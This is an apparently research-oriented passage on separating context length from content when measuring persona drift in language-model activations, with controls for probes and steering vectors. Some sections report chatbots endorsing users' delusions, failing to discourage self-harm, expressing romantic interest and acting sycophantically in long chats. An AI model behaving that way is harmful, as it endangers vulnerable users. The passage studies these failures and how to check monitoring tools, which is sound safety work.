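The regression doesn't fully support this conclusion. Suppose replies in therapy-like conversations all have projections of about 2, replies in coding conversations all have projections of about 8, and only small random changes occur within each conversation. The latest message would then predict the projection very well, because it indicates the subject, but it wouldn't predict the changes at all. This would be true even if the model ignored the latest message and responded only to the earlier ones. Separating the effect of the latest message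 from that of the earlier ones would require putting the same message after different conversations.

Ding and colleagues did this for replies and found that the same question got different answers after a coding session than after filler. The exact history seems unimportant, since shuffled or unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real one.

Length, or at least the presence of a long context, also seems to play a part. In the study of 57 sessions, the gap between the real session and an empty context was 0.68, but the gap between the real session and filler was only 0.20. The meaningless filler must therefore have lowered the score by almost half a point. It is unclear whether its length or its strangeness did this.

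More coding didn't clearly produce more drift. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was 0.68 after one step and 0.84 after 1,500 steps, a difference well within the margin of error. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 0.04 after five steps and 0.68 after 25, but it did not rise steadily after step 250.

The standard test showed the model only a window of about 30,000 characters, or perhaps 7,500 tokens, rather than the whole session. Late points in a session therefore had no more text in front of the question than earlier ones, so a flat curve is no evidence about the effect of length. When the researchers repeated the test with the full text, the gap changed by only 0.01 from the beginning of a session to the end. But the uncertainty on this figure is about 0.18 in either direction, as large as the average gap.

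The evidence therefore supports the conversation's content, including the user's messages, as the cause of drift more strongly than its length, especially for drift along the Assistant Axis. Length may still have a smaller effect.

### Closed models and very long contexts

Measuring the Assistant Axis requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't do it for closed models such as Claude or GPT-6. They can only study the replies, and the Qwen result shows that replies and projections can change independently. We therefore can't infer how far either model's activations moved from Claude Opus 5's large drift gap or GPT-6's small one.

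The three models that Lu and colleagues tested are also smaller and simpler than today's leading systems. Each either had no training in step-by-step reasoning or ran with it switched off, and none used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. The users were simulated, and real people may push a model in other directions or give up sooner.

There is even less evidence for contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. A 15-turn conversation contains only 15,000 tokens, even at 1,000 tokens per turn. Coding agent sessions run much longer, but the software often replaces older text with a summary when the context fills up (compaction). Ding and colleagues examined 169 compactions and found that they neither removed the drift nor made it worse.

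None of these studies tracks the projection on the Assistant Axis through a single context of several hundred thousand tokens. Open-weight models with long trained context lengths would make this possible. A researcher could record the projection of every reply in a long agent session and ask the same few personal questions at regular intervals in copies of the context.

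## How can the effects of length be separated from those of content?

Suppose the projection of a model's replies onto the Assistant Axis falls steadily over a 40-turn chat. By turn 40, a reply is at a later position and has more tokens before it. The topic may also have moved from work to grief, and the user may be writing less formally. The context contains many more turn markers and a lot of text that the model wrote itself. Any of these changes could lower the projection, and each control below rules out only some of them.

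### Filler of equal length

One control replaces the conversation with neutral text of the same length, as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions. If the projection falls just as much after the neutral text, the conversation's content isn't needed to explain the fall.

The lengths have to match when counted with the tested model's own tokenizer. He, Villavicencio and colleagues (2026), in *MWE-ECL*, added filler with a nominal length of 128K tokens, which produced prompts of about 137,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 154,000 for Qwen. Filler for a chat should also have the same number of turns, because Li and colleagues saw attention to the system prompt drop at the boundaries between turns.

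*MWE-ECL* tests whether a scene at the start of a long text changes how a model reads an ambiguous phrase at the end. In one item, the text opens in a warehouse that stores beans and ends with "Riley spilled the beans". He et al. point out that adding filler in between makes the text longer and moves the scene further from the question, so either could cause a decline.

Moving a scene within a text of fixed length separates the effects of length from those of content. In a pilot with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 32K tokens, a scene at the start corrected the model's wrong default reading in 90% of cases, compared with 70% for a scene in the middle or near the end. Shortening the distance between the scene and the end of the text therefore didn't help. But the pilot had only 20 items, so the difference probably comes from about two answers.

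Filler can also have effects of its own. When He and colleagues replaced the scene with an uninformative note, their eight models gave the same reading with no filler and with 128K tokens of it in only 82–96% of cases. Some of the changes may come from the order of the answer options, which sometimes differed between lengths. In another test, they put 16 cues for the wrong reading into the filler. Without the scene, DeepSeek V4 Flash then chose the right reading 38 percentage points less often. Comparing results from at least two unrelated kinds of filler is therefore worthwhile.

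### More tokens without more material

Padding lengthens the input without changing the task material. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave models many short items at once and asked questions such as how many film reviews were positive. They then added irrelevant sentences to every item, which raised the average length from about 136 to 326 tokens.

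Padding hardly changed the success rate when the number of items was fixed. Adding items had a much larger effect, and every model was right less than 20% of the time with 2,000 items. Success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and at −0.37 with total length. When Chen and colleagues compared only inputs with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero.

Counting more items is also harder, so the decline may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a change in how the model represents each item. The padding was also easy to ignore, because it repeated the same few sentences between markers that labelled it as irrelevant. A study of persona drift could use the same design by keeping the emotional messages in a chat and padding each one with neutral text.

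### Injecting relevant or irrelevant context

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, varied both the kind and the amount of context. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and added one snippet of text in each of 15 rounds. The snippets on one track were relevant and mostly accurate, with a few subtle errors, while those on the other were irrelevant or misleading. The researchers tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared each round with the same question asked without context.

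They report that four measures of drift rose and then levelled off after about five to seven rounds. The table shows these measures for Qwen2.5-7B with relevant snippets. The first measure compares hidden states, usually those of the last token in the final layer, and the other three compare attention weights. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and rank correlation measures how similarly they rank the tokens.

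| Round | Cosine distance | Increase in attention entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.87 | 0.675 | −0.093 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 1.35 | 0.686 | −0.037 |
| 7 | 0.237 | 1.71 | 0.690 | −0.017 |
| 11 | 0.242 | 1.90 | 0.691 | −0.011 |

The plateau may come largely from the measures themselves, though Wei and colleagues interpret it as "attention locking", after which errors resist correction. Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed $\ln 2$ (about 0.693), and it had already reached 97% of that after one round. From round 7, the rank correlation is close to −0.117 divided by the number of rounds, which suggests that it depends mainly on the amount of text. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B had the same divergence and correlation at round 3 to four decimal places, although two models of different sizes are unlikely to distribute their attention identically.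 Attention entropy, by contrast, was still rising at round 15.

The cosine distance is more informative, but it doesn't show a consistent effect of content. At round 15, relevant snippets had moved the hidden state further than irrelevant ones in Llama 3 8B (0.212 compared with 0.198), but less far in Qwen2.5-7B (0.228 compared with 0.273). The study had no track with neutral filler, and Wei and colleagues don't report matching the lengths of the two kinds of snippet. The study's results on wrong answers also need checking, because Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have ten identical figures at both round 7 and round 15.

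### The same message at different depths

Researchers can also keep the final message fixed and vary how much of the conversation comes before it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with real chats from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusions, linked to their chatbot use. In the basic test, a model reads up to 20 messages and writes the next reply. Another model then judges whether the reply shows a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion.

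For GPT-5.4, the researchers also prepended up to 400 earlier messages from the same chat. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Adding messages lengthens the context, but it also adds earlier replies with the same behaviour, which the model may simply continue. To separate the two, Moore and colleagues fitted the equation

$$y = \alpha + \beta_d\,\frac{N}{100} + \beta_p\,\frac{p}{0.1} + \varepsilon ,$$

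where $y$ is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if not, $N$ is the number of extra messages, $p$ is the share of earlier assistant replies that show the same behaviour, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_d$ estimates the effect of 100 extra messages when this share stays the same.

By this estimate, 100 extra messages raised delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic interest, by about 6. They made the model discourage harm about 4 points less often. The effects on sycophancy and on facilitating harm were not distinguishable from zero.

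Moore and colleagues conclude that depth has an effect beyond that of accumulated assistant content. The regression supports a weaker conclusion, because the number of earlier replies that endorse a delusion can grow while their share stays fixed. At a share of 20%, there are 2 such replies among 10 and 40 among 200. The equation also omits what the user wrote and any other behaviours in the model's replies. The judging method matched human labels only about 78% of the time, and errors in $p$ can shift some of its effect onto $N$. The depth coefficient therefore still includes some effects of content. Replacing the extra messages with filler of equal length would show how large those effects are.

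Only long chats have 350 earlier messages to add, so comparing results at different depths may also mean comparing different chats. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for some behaviours with the same set of chats at every depth.

### Truncated and replayed histories

Truncation removes earlier messages instead of adding them. If the projection recovers after a researcher removes the first half of a chat, either the content or the length of that half was lowering it. Replacing the first half with equally long filler can help show which. In both tests, the model has to process the edited chat again from the beginning. Deleting entries from the cache isn't enough, because the cached states of later tokens can still carry information from the deleted text.

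Replaying a fixed transcript gives every model the same content and nearly the same length. However, the model reads replies it may never have written, and Moore and colleagues warn that this can push it into a state it wouldn't reach in a typical conversation. Replay can also understate a behaviour. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviours in 50% of replayed cases, compared with 86% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o itself. Part of this gap arises because the researchers selected chats that contained such behaviour. The original chats may also have included system prompts or memories that the replay lacked.

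Letting the model write its own replies is more realistic, but the conversations then diverge in length and content. Using both methods is a good compromise, and Lampinen and colleagues did so for the factuality direction. They also compared generic questions with questions on the conversation's topic, which is another useful control because both kinds of question follow the same text.

### Repeated text and shifted positions

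Repeating the same block of text keeps the wording constant while the position changes. When *Short Data, Long Context* did this with Llama-4 Scout, the ten most likely next tokens at the end of each block stayed largely the same, but their probabilities and order varied with position.

Unless a mask stops the repeated blocks from attending to one another, the number of tokens each block can attend to changes along with its position. The repetition also affects content, because the model can easily predict the next word by copying from an earlier block. With the mask, RoPE should give every block the same activations, so the masked version mainly checks that the experiment works as intended.

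A researcher can also keep the text the same and change its position numbers. Adding 10,000 to every position should have no effect with RoPE, which depends on the distance between tokens, but it would matter in a model with learned absolute positions. To test distance under RoPE, the researcher can leave a gap in the numbering, for example by giving the context positions 0 to 999 and starting the question at 11,000. This moves the question 10,000 positions further away without adding a token. Such a gap is unlikely to occur in training, though, so the jump itself may affect the results.

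Gollapudi and colleagues did the opposite in their retrieval test, adding tokens without adding new distances.

### Checking the measurement itself

A projection can fall because the whole activation has moved, even if the movement has nothing to do with the concept. Random directions show how much of a fall to expect in that case. If the average activation shifts by a vector $\Delta$ in a space with $d$ coordinates, its projection on a random direction $r$ of length one satisfies

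$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta\cdot r)^2\big] = \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{d} .$$

For example, a shift of norm 64 in 4,096 dimensions typically changes the projection onto a random direction by about 1. A fall of 3.0 along the concept's direction would then be unusually large.

This baseline is somewhat too easy to beat, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a fitted probe may happen to lie near one of those directions. A stricter baseline is a probe refitted on randomly shuffled labels. For steering, Vitenko compared the real vector with a random one of the same norm. Neither baseline is enough to establish the cause of a shift, because context length could affect the concept's direction more than others.

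The first token's large norm can make any statistic pooled across positions change with length. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore also calculated the variation in norms at each position separately. Another remedy is to exclude tokens with outlying norms from the statistics but keep them in the context.

Subtracting the average activation at each position removes any shift that is common to all texts. Dong and colleagues used this method to separate positional vectors from the rest of the activation. If the projection still falls after the subtraction, an average effect of position or token count can't explain it. But the average must come from other texts. If every chat in a study becomes more emotional over time, subtracting the average over those chats would remove the emotional shift the researcher wants to measure. The method also doesn't remove changes in the activations' spread.

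### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher asks a model the same question in a fresh chat, after 10,000 tokens of emotional conversation, and after 10,000 tokens of neutral filler with the same number of turns. The average projection of the reply is 8.0 in the fresh chat, 5.0 after the emotional conversation and 5.8 after the filler. The fall is therefore 3.0 in the emotional chat and 2.2 in the filler, which suggests the split

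$$3.0 = \underbrace{2.2}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{0.8}_{\text{content}} .$$

The difference of 0.8 between the two contexts was measured, but attributing the remaining 2.2 to length requires two assumptions. The filler's content must have no effect, and the effects of length and content must be *additive*, meaning that length lowers the projection by the same amount whatever the text is about.

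The effects of length and content don't simply add if, for instance, the projection can't fall by much more than 3. The emotional content might then lower it by 2.5 in a short chat, but by only 0.8 more once length has already lowered it by 2.2. The researcher can check for this by repeating the comparison with short contexts.

| Fall in the projection | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
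| Neutral filler | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Emotional chat, if the effects are additive | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Emotional chat, if the projection has a lower limit | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Emotional chat, if the effect of content builds up | 0.2 | 3.0 |

In the additive case, the emotional chat lowers the projection by 0.8 more than filler at both lengths. In the other two cases, the difference changes with length (from 2.5 to 0.8, or from 0.1 to 0.8), so no single number describes the effect of content. The last case is quite plausible, because a longer emotional chat also contains more emotional messages. Padding a fixed set of emotional messages with filler would show whether the extra messages or the extra tokens cause the increase.

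The result also needs an error estimate. If the averages after the emotional chat and after the filler each have a standard error of 0.3, their difference has a standard error of about 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of content is then roughly 0 to 1.6, so the researcher would need more conversations to be confident that content had any effect.

### Checking a short-prompt tool before using it on long inputs

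The same controls can test a probe, SAE feature or steering vector that researchers fitted on short prompts:

1. Choose the lengths and kinds of conversation that the tool will encounter, and keep the model's context-extension settings the same throughout.
2. Prepare test items with known answers. Present each one alone, and then after contexts of several lengths, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens.
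3. At each length, use two kinds of neutral filler and several realistic conversations, including some in which the model wrote its own replies.
4. Measure whether the tool still works, and not just whether its scores have moved. For a probe or a concept direction, check how well it separates correct from incorrect answers, both on general questions and on the conversation's topic. For an SAE feature, check whether its label still predicts when it is active. For a steering vector, compare its effect on behaviour with that of a random vector of the same length.
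5. For a probe that scores whole inputs, look at the token scores before aggregation, then measure false alarms on harmless inputs of each length.
6. Match the remedy to the failure. If all scores shift together, a new threshold may be enough. If the tool separates the answers less well at every length beyond the short prompts, fit it again with long contexts included. If it reverses in certain conversations, a new threshold can't correct it, so don't rely on it in conversations of that kind.
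7. Test the corrected tool on conversations that played no part in the earlier steps.
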